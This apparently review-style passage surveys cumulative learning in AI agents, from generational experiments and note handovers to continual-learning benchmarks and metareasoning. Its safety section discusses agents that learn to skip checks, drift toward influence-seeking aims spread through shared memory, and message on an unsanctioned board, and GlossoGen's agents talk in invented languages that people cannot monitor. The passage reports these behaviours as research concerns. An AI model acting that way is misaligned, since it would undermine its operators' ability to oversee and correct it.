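Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a harder kind of transmission, in which the learner sees only what another agent does. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert moving between goals in a three-dimensional world. The expert was sometimes absent during training, so the agents had to learn to continue without it. The work covered a single handover from expert to student, and knowledge needs more than one to accumulate.

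*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extended knowledge transfer between agents to several generations. In one task, an agent has to work out a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each wrong guess. In another, it has to visit goals in an unknown order on a grid while seeing only the nearest cells. The agents can watch a predecessor attempt the same task, but they receive no reward for copying it, so they have to learn when imitation helps.

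In the version that accumulates knowledge in context, researchers first train an agent's weights alongside a demonstrator that is given the answer but makes random errors. The agent gets several trials with each sequence, and its chance of seeing the demonstrator falls steadily from 100% in the first trial to zero in the last. With four trials, the chances are 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. The early trials teach the agent to learn from the demonstrator, whose errors also teach it that demonstrations can be wrong. The last trial forces it to act independently.

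The researchers then freeze the weights, remove the demonstrator and present a new sequence. The first generation has to explore without help. Its agents then repeat what they did in their final trial while the next generation watches, and each later generation does the same. The agents hold everything they pass on in their temporary internal state, which plays roughly the same role as a language model's context window.

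In the version where knowledge accumulates in the weights, a lifetime is a whole training run. Each generation starts with random weights and trains in an environment that also contains trained agents from the previous generation, which it sees less and less often as training goes on.

Cook and colleagues counted accumulation as a success only if the last generation did better than a single agent with as much experience as all the generations combined. Both versions passed this test on the digit and grid tasks. In the digit task, agents accumulating in context surpassed the flawed demonstrators they had trained with. When agents accumulated in weights, those with one generation before them outperformed a single agent trained for as long as five generations.

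Part of that advantage came from starting afresh. A single agent tends to rely too much on its early experience and stop improving, much like the networks that lose plasticity. Resetting the last layers of a single agent's network during training also improved it, although combining resets with generations worked best. The comparison also matches the single agent's experience only to that of one line of descent. Each generation had three to eight agents, so the chain as a whole appears to have had several times as much experience.

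The experiments also showed that a demonstrator can be too accurate. In the digit task, agents that trained with very accurate demonstrators accumulated less later on, because they relied on copying and didn't learn to explore. Agents that trained with very inaccurate ones never learned to use a predecessor. The best level of accuracy was higher in the grid task, where following another agent is itself difficult. Even there, agents usually did slightly worse in the last trial or two, when they mostly had no demonstration.

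### Notes from one language model to the next

Language models can explain what they have learned, which should make that knowledge easier to pass on. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with a version of the experiment by Tessler and colleagues. Liu's version uses 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, an agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, but nothing on the screen explains this.

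The rules of each world fit into 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 96% of lives when it had a note from the world's designer, and in fewer than 1% without one. The rules are therefore short enough for a note and a model can act on them, so if a chain of agents fails, it fails for some other reason.

Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and kept the full record with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received a note of up to 300 characters and wrote a new one for its successor. All six models did worse in the chain. After eight generations, the chain had got about as far as the single agent after four lives.

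Two further experiments identified where knowledge was lost. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself reduce performance. In the other experiment, agents still played from a 300-character note, but the writer of each note could read the record of every earlier life. This recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest, although in a breakdown for three models, only the two stronger ones recovered most of it. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the notes contained 47% of a world's rules, compared with 24% in the ordinary chain.

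Most of the damage came from summarising summaries. In the world of dials and lamps, an agent may see too few combinations in one life to work out what a lamp means. It can report that pressing a button ended its life, but not the wider pattern. The full record of several lives would show the pattern, but by then the agents in the ordinary chain have only a list of guesses. Telling the writers to include evidence, revise the old note or keep a structured list of confirmed and open points made little difference.

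The human chains kept up with lone players, but this doesn't show that people are better than models at passing on knowledge. Tessler's players had two lives each and wrote longer messages, and longer notes helped Liu's models too. The tasks also differed from making paper planes, where someone can copy a good plane without knowing why it flies well. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review, reports experiments in which a solution improved over generations because people copied the successful versions, even though they did not understand it. In Liu's worlds, a successor needs to know the rule, because the layout and starting values change with every life and repeating an old solution works at most 5% of the time.

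Stronger models had the same problem in harder worlds. The loss was greatest in worlds that took a model more than a couple of lives to learn. That is a problem for cumulative learning, which depends on passing on what agents have only partly worked out. The billing company would therefore do better to keep the logs of every session and rewrite the guide from them, instead of having each agent edit the last agent's summary. This is easy with eight short lives, but six months of logs would not fit in a context window, so the company would have to decide which parts to reread.

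### Shared memories and invented languages

In larger groups, agents can draw on a common store of knowledge. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) proposes a cycle for doing this. A generator creates problems slightly beyond the group's current ability. Agents solve them independently, and other agents check the answers. The best verified solutions enter a shared memory of limited size,

$$\mathcal{M}_{t+1} = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathcal{M}_t \cup \{(q, a^*)\}, Q\right)$$

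where $q$ is a problem, $a^*$ its verified solution, and $Q$ a measure of quality. The agents then train on this memory using low-rank adaptation, which moves the group's discoveries into their weights. The cycle includes all of Mesoudi and Thornton's criteria, at least on paper. Its weak point is the checking. If the agents are copies of one model, they may all accept the same wrong answer, and training would then build the mistake into every one of them.

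*TerraLingua* (2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated world with limited resources, where they could create lasting artefacts for others to find. Under some conditions, the agents extended one another's artefacts over long sequences and set up rules to govern themselves, while under others their societies collapsed or stopped building on earlier work. Knowledge accumulated only when the environment was stable enough, each agent was limited in what it could do alone, and artefacts outlasted their makers.

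In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages to communicate with one another. Only sufficiently strong models could invent one, but some of the languages then passed to new agents, including weaker ones that could not have constructed them alone. These weaker agents had acquired something they could get only from others, which is often considered the mark of human culture. The results varied widely, though, and learning a finished language is only one step in cumulative learning. *GlossoGen* also raises the safety concern that people might be unable to monitor agents that communicate in their own language. Shared memory could spread unwanted goals in the same way as useful facts.

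### When copying replaces exploring

Advice can prevent a learner from discovering that the advice is wrong. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built game-playing agents that treat a message as evidence about the rules, to be combined with what they see for themselves. For any theory $T$ of how the game works, experience $E$ and message $L$, the agent calculates

$$P(T \mid E, L) \propto P(E \mid T)\, P(L \mid T)\, P(T).$$

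The agent uses a language model to estimate the middle term, which is the probability that a player who believed $T$ would have written the message.

As an illustration, suppose that an agent initially gives a 10% chance to the theory that yellow blocks are deadly. It then reads "avoid yellow". A player who believed the theory would write this half the time, and one who didn't would write it 5% of the time. The chance that yellow is deadly rises to

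$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 53\%.$$

An agent warned that yellow blocks are harmful could disprove the warning by touching one without harm. But an agent that follows the warning never touches one, so it passes the same warning to its successor. Colas and colleagues ran chains of ten agents with two lives each. Performance generally improved, but it sometimes fell when a message steered the next agent away from better alternatives.

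Language-model agents with written memories have similar problems. Liu cites studies in which agents copied a wrong record into later tasks, trusted notes that current evidence contradicted, or let a stored conclusion shape what they observed. An agent that leaves the note "never edit the rounding code" might prevent every later agent from fixing a mistake there.

Copying also makes a population more alike. Cook and colleagues cite simulations by Perez and colleagues in which similar agents became less diverse when they had more chances to learn from one another. Some convergence is harmless. In Caldwell and Millen's experiment, later paper planes resembled one another even across separate chains, probably because some designs flew better. But a group can also settle on a mediocre solution before anyone has tried a better one. In Henrich's terms, a thousand copies of one model reading the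 same notes have a large $N$ but perhaps a small $\beta$, since they tend to make the same guesses. A company could counter this by having some agents work without the notes.

### Training on the output of earlier models

Models also learn from earlier models through training text, since people publish model-written text on the web and developers have models write training examples. If every model trained only on the output of the one before it, rare material would disappear and errors would build up, which researchers call model collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) connects this with iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. Theories of iterated learning predict that such chains drift away from the original evidence, towards what the learners already expect.

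Chance alone can cause the loss. Suppose each model writes 1,000 sentences and the next model learns to reproduce their word frequencies exactly. A word with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in any given sentence has a $0.999^{1000}$ chance, or about 37%, of appearing in none of them. If it doesn't appear, the next model never uses it, so no later model can learn it.

The frequencies of other words also become less accurate. If a word's true frequency is $p$ and each batch contains $n$ sentences, the random error (measured as variance) is $p(1-p)/n$ after the first batch and about $t$ times as large after $t$ batches.

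The usual reply is that developers don't have to throw the original text away. Suppose each model trains on the original batch plus everything that later models have written. By generation $t$, the newest batch makes up only one $t$-th of the data, so it adds only $1/t^2$ as much random error as it would alone. The total then stays below

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots\right) \approx 1.64 \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

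however many generations follow. The rare word also survives as long as it was in the original text.

Keeping the original data limits this kind of damage, but if each model slightly overuses common phrases, that bias still builds up in the growing pool, at a slowing rate. Developers can cap the bias by keeping a fixed share of original text in every training set. With half the data original, the total bias in this simple model never exceeds what a single generation adds.

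The calculation also assumes that each model learns from everything its predecessor wrote. If developers keep only proofs that a checker accepts or programs that pass their tests, the selection adds information that the earlier model didn't reliably have, so training on the selected output can improve the next model. It may still reduce variety, because testing programs for correctness doesn't favor programs that differ from one another.

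### Model releases as generations

Successive releases of commercial models already form generations in a loose sense. New models learn from text that older models wrote, and smaller models often train on larger models' solutions, as in the experiments with Didolkar's handbook. This cycle of change, inheritance and improvement has repeated many times.

People still make most of the decisions between one generation of models and the next, as they do in the rest of training. For example, they choose which outputs to keep and which older model should act as teacher. Much of what accumulates is in the developers' code, datasets and papers, so the learner is the whole company, including its models. In Cook's experiments, by contrast, the code that ran the generations was fixed in advance, and the agents had to find the improvements themselves.

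The next model does not inherit what a billing agent learns in use unless the developers collect the record and train on it, so the company usually has to pass that knowledge on through its own notes.

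## Testing whether a system learns cumulatively

Suppose the billing company has kept its agent's notes for six months and wants to know whether they help. The agent fixed 60% of faults in its first month and 72% in its last. This increase doesn't show that the notes help, because the later faults may have been easier, or the developer may have replaced the model with a better one. The company has to run the same model on the same faults twice, once with the notes and once without.

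Suppose the agent then scores 72% with its notes and 70% without them, while a second agent, built on an older model, scores 60% with its notes and 40% without. The first agent is better to use today, but almost all of its score comes from training. Its notes added 2 points and the second agent's added 20, so a ranking by final score would put the agent that learned less first.

### Transfer, retention and gain

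To measure learning over a sequence of related tasks, let $R_{i,j}$ be a system's score on task $j$ after it has worked through the first $i$ tasks. Its score with no experience is then $R_{0,j}$. Forward transfer to task $j$ is

$$R_{j-1,j} - R_{0,j}$$

and retention of task $j$ at the end of $n$ tasks is

$$R_{n,j} - R_{j,j}.$$

The second number is negative if the system has forgotten something and positive if later tasks improved its performance on an earlier one.

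In the billing example, the agent might pass 50% of the tests on the dinar job when it starts fresh and 70% when it has done the yen job first, which is a forward transfer of 20 points. If it scores 80% on yen jobs right after learning about yen but 65% after the dinar job, its retention is −15 points. The retests need new yen jobs of similar difficulty, since the agent could otherwise reuse its old patch. The tester also has to restore the agent's notes after each retest, because the agent can learn from the retest itself.

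Forward transfer can come from something trivial, such as knowing what form the answers should take, as may have happened with the healthcare questions in Guan and colleagues' experiments. A third agent can help rule this out if it gets the same amount of experience in the same format, but on unrelated jobs. If it improves just as much, the first agent probably learned the format.

A test of cumulative learning should also include tasks that combine several earlier lessons. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in a physical setting, has 168 basic tasks and 100 advanced ones. An agent practises two related basic tasks and then attempts an advanced task that combines them. The paper treats the success rate on advanced tasks as a direct measure of continual learning, but a capable agent could succeed without learning anything from the practice. The better measure is the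 improvement over an agent that attempts the advanced task without practice, a condition the benchmark also tests.

A test of cumulative learning should score new tasks separately from practised ones. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) compared methods that improve an agent by changing its instructions or harness. After GEPA, one such method, rewrote the instructions using a set of command-line tasks, the agent passed 70.8% of that set. On a set of 22 that added new tasks to the old ones, it passed 54.5%, slightly below the unmodified agent's 56.8%. Its score on the new tasks alone must have been lower still. The paper's own method, RELAI-VCL, reached 72.7% on all 22 and 65.0% on the new tasks, about 15 points above the unmodified agent, but with so few tasks that is a difference of three at most.

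Experience can also help an agent at different stages of its work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* separately measures the effect of experience on the agent's starting point, exploration and final result. An agent whose experience only gives it a better start may end with the same result as an agent without experience.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these ideas. It has 301 problems in six sequences. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that recurs across its problems and that a system should be able to learn only by working through them.

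| Sequence | Length | What a system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including those now silent |
| Bug fixing | 19 issues in two Python projects | Where the relevant code is and how to run the tests |
| Survival estimates for a fictional disease | 20 datasets from five studies | Which traits matter, despite different coding in each study |
| Database questions | 40 questions | What the tables mean, and what changed halfway |
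| Poker | 120 hands | How each of three types of opponent plays |
| Furniture sales forecasts | 12 years | Growth rates that hold across stores |

The database closely resembles the billing software. It stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars, under abbreviated column names. An agent may run up to 15 queries per question. A correct answer scores the fraction of those queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. After question 20, the database gains a column with updated electronics prices but keeps the old one. An agent that relies on its earlier findings will get a plausible but outdated price.

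Two of the paper's authors first checked the design of each sequence. Two or three specialists in the field then judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early problems would help with later ones, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure. The specialists spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review, but they reviewed descriptions of the tasks. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, runs a public leaderboard for it. *Continual Learning Bench*, as the leaderboard is titled, describes work on measuring human performance as still under way, so how much a person would learn from these sequences is unknown.

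The bug-fixing sequence has another weakness. It uses public code from established open-source projects, so a model may know some of it from pretraining.

The benchmark compares a stateful system, which keeps its experience, with a stateless version of itself that starts each problem afresh. The gain on problem $t$ is

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{sf}} - r_t^{\text{sl}}$$

where $r_t^{\text{sf}}$ is the stateful system's reward and $r_t^{\text{sl}}$ the stateless one's. This is forward transfer, measured at every step. To average over tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

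$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{sf}} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}.$$

For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 22.05 out of 40 on the database questions with its experience and 8.20 without it. It gained 13.85 of a possible 31.80 points, or 43.6%.

By this formula, the two billing agents had normalised gains of 7% (2 of 30 points) and 33% (20 of 60). However, an agent that improved from 90% to 95% would get 50% for a gain of only 5 points. The normalised gain is useful only alongside the plain gain and the score.

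### Did plain context beat memory systems?

The researchers tested five models with six ways of keeping experience. The simplest, in-context learning, leaves the whole history in the context window. Another gives the model a notepad, which it updates at every turn. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a file of advice. Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, each keep one long conversation and compress it as it grows.

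The score column in the table puts each system on a scale where 0% is the score of GPT-5.4 without memory and 100% is the maximum. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Score | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% | $18 |
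| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 10.2% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% | $32 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 8.0% | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | −0.2% | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% | $14 |
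| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues' results show that no dedicated memory system was clearly better than leaving everything in the context window. They conclude that plain context outperforms these systems, which is a stronger claim than the results support. GPT-5.4 gained more than twice as much with plain context as with ACE or the notepad, and ACE cost over three times as much as plain context. But Mem0 matched plain context in gain and cost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more with a notepad than with plain context.

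Even the top result, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain context, depends heavily on one sequence. The model captured about 71% of the possible gain in furniture sales, which accounts for nearly half of its average, and about 3% in poker.

The smaller differences are also less certain than the margins suggest. The researchers ran nearly every system five times with memory but only once without it. The plain-context, notepad, Mem0 and ACE versions of GPT-5.4 differ mainly in how they remember, so their scores without memory should be similar. On bug fixing, those scores ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19, while the gains from memory ranged from 0.6 to 3.0. Chance variation in the runs without memory could account for much of the difference in gains.

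Memory sometimes made performance much worse. Over the 120 hands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) without memory and only 115 with its notepad. In the sales task, one agent reacted to its latest score and ignored the longer record. It decided it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York and forecast almost no growth for five years. After the next round, it decided it had underestimated demand for the same product and forecast growth of about 16% a year.

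The researchers also separately measured gains on the first problem after each change in conditions, such as a new poker opponent. These gains show that old knowledge helped in a new situation, while gains on later problems may only reflect adaptation to the new conditions. ACE and plain context with GPT-5.4 had almost no gain on first problems, so GPT-5.4's respectable 20.1% is weak evidence of cumulative learning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain on first problems, although it adapted less well to new information.

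### Controlling how tasks relate

A memory system can look useless simply because the tasks have nothing in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two kinds of task sequence. The designers build compositional streams so that later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and naive streams without planning for such reuse. The tasks cover coding, research and reasoning about language.

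The memory designs were hard to tell apart on the naive streams, while the compositional streams showed more clearly which designs could pick up new knowledge. On naive streams and on tasks held back for later testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. The team also built MemProbe, which stores records of past work, general insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences before saving them. It is mainly a tool for finding out which of these choices matter.

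Both benchmarks support two conclusions. First, a test of cumulative learning can't simply be a series of problems from an ordinary benchmark. Asawa and colleagues reject this approach because such problems are meant to be independent, and a strong model can solve them without learning anything from one to the next. Shu and colleagues found in practice that such sequences reveal little. Second, adding memory can reduce an agent's performance.

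The results from *AGENTCL* also suggest caution about designed task sequences, including those in *Continual Learning Bench*. Gains were clearest in sequences designed to make reuse helpful. A company's work isn't ordered that way, so its agent may learn less from it than a benchmark suggests.

An alternative is to use tasks in the order they actually occurred. *SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) arranges bug reports from software projects chronologically. The relations between these tasks are real, but there may not be much to reuse from one to the next. Asawa and colleagues point out that its pass-or-fail scoring leaves strong models little room to improve, so their own bug-fixing task also rewards speed. *Continual Learning Exam* covers a much wider range of work, with 120 sequences from 89 professional roles, but each sequence has only five levels. More than 50 industry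 experts created the sequences and 16,125 criteria for grading the results.

### Results for newer models

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, none of them with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. It had no entry for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Some values differed slightly from the paper's. Mem0 now had a higher average gain than plain context with GPT-5.4 (0.224 against 0.189), which further weakens the general claim that plain context is better.

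Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* includes newer models. An agent plays an obscure wilderness-exploration board game ten times and keeps notes. Each game has up to 21 objectives to reach. The first eight games are practice, and the agent's score is the better of its last two. To measure learning, Epoch AI subtracts from this the better score of an agent that plays only two games, with no practice.

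In July 2026, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. This is the best evidence in either benchmark that newer models learn more from their own notes. But it comes from only one game, and Epoch AI does not list separate learning scores for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

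The harness also affects these results, because it compresses older text when an agent's context reaches a set limit. Changing that limit moved some scores by one to three objectives, about as much as most models gained from practice. More context evidently helps some models and hurts others. With a limit of 250,000 tokens instead of a much higher one, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower and GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher.

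A different problem arose with GPT-6 Astra, which scored far above earlier models by exploiting a card that lets a player avoid much of the difficulty caused by fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning about the game as a whole. The trick was legitimate, but a high total score doesn't show whether a model discovered it through practice or could have used it in its first game.

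Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. A company using agents for practical work would have no reason to withhold this help.

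### Months of work, new concepts and successors

*Continual Learning Bench* and *MetaClaw* (2026) both cover far less work than a new employee's first six months. The longest sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* has 120 hands of poker, and most sequences have a few dozen problems. *MetaClaw* has 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays, but a day in its first part has 10 to 15 questions.

Short tests can even put systems in the wrong order. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measured how performance on 134 tasks improved over 12 hours of work. The average for each model closely followed the curve

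$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the level that the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ controls its shape. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ceiling of 0.55 and got halfway in 0.8 hours, with $\beta = 0.93$. GLM 5.1 had a higher ceiling of 0.63 but needed 4.8 hours, with $\beta = 0.44$. After 12 hours, the curves give Claude about 0.51 and GLM about 0.38. If both continued unchanged, GLM would overtake Claude after roughly 360 hours. Nobody should rely on a forecast 30 times as long as the data, but the 12-hour result is no better as a guide to months of work. These curves also describe improvement within a task, which may not carry over to the next one.

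Current benchmarks also rarely require new concepts. A model that starts on the database already knows about cents, dollars and renamed columns, and only has to discover which of these apply. A harder test would include later problems that, like sorting for DreamCoder, are impractical to solve without some intermediate concept. It would check whether the system forms that concept and reuses it.

Finally, the same system gathers and uses the experience in these benchmarks. To test whether it can pass on what it knows, a tester could give its notes to a fresh copy or a different model and measure how much the recipient's performance improves. *Learning on the Job* did this for a single handover. A test of accumulation would need several successive handovers and a comparison with a single agent that had as much experience as the whole chain.

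### Safety tests for a system that keeps learning

Developers usually test a model's safety before release, when an agent built on it has not yet taken any notes from its work. A billing agent might later record that refunds below 50 dinars need no approval, because a manager once allowed one without it. The developer tested the model without this note, so the results don't cover how the agent will now handle refunds.

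Some AI safety researchers argued in 2026 that an agent's goals could change in the same way. They reasoned that developers choose training tasks partly to avoid encouraging bad behaviour, but nobody selects an agent's daily work for that purpose. If skipping a check closes more support tickets, an agent that learns from results may keep skipping checks, and may come to value closed tickets over solved problems.

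The next step is reflection, in which an agent with a lasting memory may notice conflicts between its aims, settle them, and save the outcome. In doing so, it might replace several specific aims with a simpler, more general one. The new aim would fit the old cases but could lead to unexpected behaviour in new ones. If many agents share a memory, others could adopt the new aim. Aims that lead agents to seek influence might spread best, because agents with those aims would have a reason to pass them on.

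Some evidence supports parts of this argument. The agents in *Continual Learning Bench* often kept wrong beliefs despite feedback, and rules written by one model have changed how another performs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. But none of these findings shows an agent acquiring a lasting new goal at work, generalising it through reflection and passing it to others. The researchers who made the argument proposed experiments on goal change, such as training models with conflicting goals and observing what happens. They also accepted that current agents are very weak continual learners.

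The strongest reply is that an agent with fixed weights keeps what it has learned in files, which people can search, correct or restore to an earlier version. Written memories could make an agent easier to supervise, because they record what it has concluded and why. A company can therefore let its agents learn and still control what they retain.

This reply is convincing for one agent with a short file. It is weaker for a thousand agents that write to a shared memory all day, because nobody could read it all and a harmful entry may look like ordinary advice. The reply also depends on developers continuing to store what agents learn as text. If updating the weights worked much better, companies that relied on notes might lose business to those that didn't.

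Testers can adapt the comparison used to measure gain by running the same safety tests on an agent with an empty memory and on one with a copy of its current notes. Any difference beyond normal variation between runs would be an effect of what it had learned. Before giving other agents access to a shared memory, they could also test a new agent that has only read the notes. Making these tests realistic is difficult. An agent with months of records about a company's customers and staff may behave differently in an invented scenario that doesn't match those records, and testing it in its real job costs more and risks real harm.

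Tests of dangerous knowledge would need repeating too. Developers can leave dangerous material, such as information about weapons, out of a model's pretraining text, but this gives less protection if the agent can find the same material while working and save it for later.

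## Deciding which computation to do next

An agent with six months of good notes still has to decide, on every job, which notes and files to read, which tests to run, and when to stop and change the code. Every step takes time, and some steps make no difference to what the agent finally does. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computation to perform next and when to stop and act. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces its theory to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and the mathematician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve a decision. Good wanted to use this method to control a chess program's search. He later used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort spent deliberating.

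### What a computation is worth

Suppose that on Friday the billing agent can add dinars in two ways. Option A adds another special case, like Monday's repair for yen, and scores 0.6 for usefulness. Option B replaces the special cases with a table of currencies. It scores 0.9 if the whole program takes its currency rules from one file, which the agent thinks is 40% likely, and 0.3 otherwise. B's expected score is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.54$, so an agent that had to act immediately should choose A.

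The agent could also search the code first and find out. It would then choose B 40% of the time and A otherwise, for an expected worth of $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.72$. Searching raises the expected worth by 0.12, the chance that it changes the agent's choice (0.4) times the gain when it does (0.3). The agent should therefore search if the time and money it would spend are worth 0.05, but add the special case without searching if they are worth 0.15.

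The value of a computation $c$ that the agent performs just before acting is therefore

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu'_i\right] - \max_i \mu_i - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the expected worth of option $i$ now and $\mu'_i$ is its expected worth after the computation. If no possible result would change the choice, the first two terms are equal and the computation is worth less than nothing, however interesting its result.

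The value of the search also depends on how close A and B are in expected worth. If $p$ is the chance that B is the good option, the search improves the decision by $0.3p$ when $p$ is below one half and by $0.3(1-p)$ when it is above. The improvement peaks at 0.15 when $p$ is one half, because A and B then have the same expected worth. Searching subtracts 0.05 from this improvement, so it is worthwhile when $p$ is between one sixth and five sixths. The agent's estimate of 40% could therefore be quite wrong, and it would still be right to search.

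Costs can be harder to put into numbers. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz considered a doctor who uses a diagnostic program. He defined the net value of a computation as the increase in the value of the medical decision minus the cost of the reasoning. That cost includes the delay, which matters more for some patients than for others, and can include the doctor's difficulty in understanding the program's recommendation. Horvitz pointed out that exact reasoning with probabilities can take exponentially longer as a problem grows, so a rough method may be the better choice even for someone who accepts that the exact method gives better answers.

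### Looking more than one step ahead

The formula above assumes that the agent acts right after the computation. Suppose now that A is worth 0.5, and B is worth 0.9 if both the invoice code and the reporting code can use the currency table, and 0 otherwise. The two conditions are independent, and each holds with probability 0.5, so B's expected value is $0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.225$. Each check of a condition subtracts 0.02 from the value the agent ends up with.

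If the agent checks the invoice code and the answer is yes, B's expected value rises to 0.45, still below A's 0.5. If the answer is no, B is worthless. The agent would choose A either way, so the check by itself is worth −0.02, and an agent that looks only one step ahead will stop deliberating.

A better plan is to check the invoice code first, and the reporting code only if the first answer is yes. Both conditions hold a quarter of the time, and choosing B then gains 0.4, so the plan improves the decision by 0.10 on average. The agent always runs the first check and runs the second check half of the time, which reduces the average gain by 0.03, to 0.07.

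The full definition of the value of computation allows for such plans. *Principles of Metareasoning*, which Russell and Eric Wefald published in 1991, counted the improvement from doing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of everything the agent would do. Later researchers restated this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of making choices in sequence. In the version in *Learning to select computations* (2017), the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations. One further action is to stop thinking and take the option that looks best. With a fixed cost $c$ per computation, a policy $\pi$ for choosing computations is worth

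$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of computations before stopping and $S_N$ is what the agent knows by then.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends a computation, the best policy would also compute something. An agent that follows the rule may therefore stop too early, but it never continues when it should have stopped. They also proposed a "blinkered" rule, under which the agent plans any number of computations but only about one option at a time. In the example with two conditions, both checks concern B, so an agent using the blinkered rule finds the right plan. In simulated choices among 25 options with unknown success rates, the blinkered rule did best across a wide range of penalties per simulation. An agent using the one-step rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice,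 and it did little better when the penalty was lowered.

On average, the best policy loses no more by checking than it could gain from a better choice, but it can lose more in a particular case. If knowing everything would improve the choice by 0.10 and each check reduces the payoff by 0.02, the best policy makes at most five checks on average. To see how it can exceed this limit, suppose that one repair works half the time and another works either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal chances. The agent tests the second repair twice, and it works once and fails once. These results cancel out, so the agent's beliefs about the repair are the same as at the start. If testing was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile now, and the results could cancel out again any number of times. The agent can't recover the loss from earlier tests, so that loss shouldn't affect its decision to continue.

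### Why nobody solves the problem exactly

The number of possible states of knowledge grows exponentially with the number of checks an agent can run. With twenty yes-or-no checks, each can be not yet run, answered yes or answered no, which gives $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, states. A complete solution would give the best next check for each state, even if the agent is only choosing between two options. Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that choosing computations is often harder than the problem they are meant to solve.

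Approximations such as the one-step and blinkered rules reduce the work by ignoring most combinations of computations. A system can also learn from practice decisions how much a kind of computation tends to help. It can start from two limits. The improvement from continuing in the best way is at least the improvement from one computation and at most the improvement from knowing everything. In the example with two conditions, these limits are zero and 0.10. After many similar decisions, the system can learn where the true value usually lies between such limits, without working through every plan.

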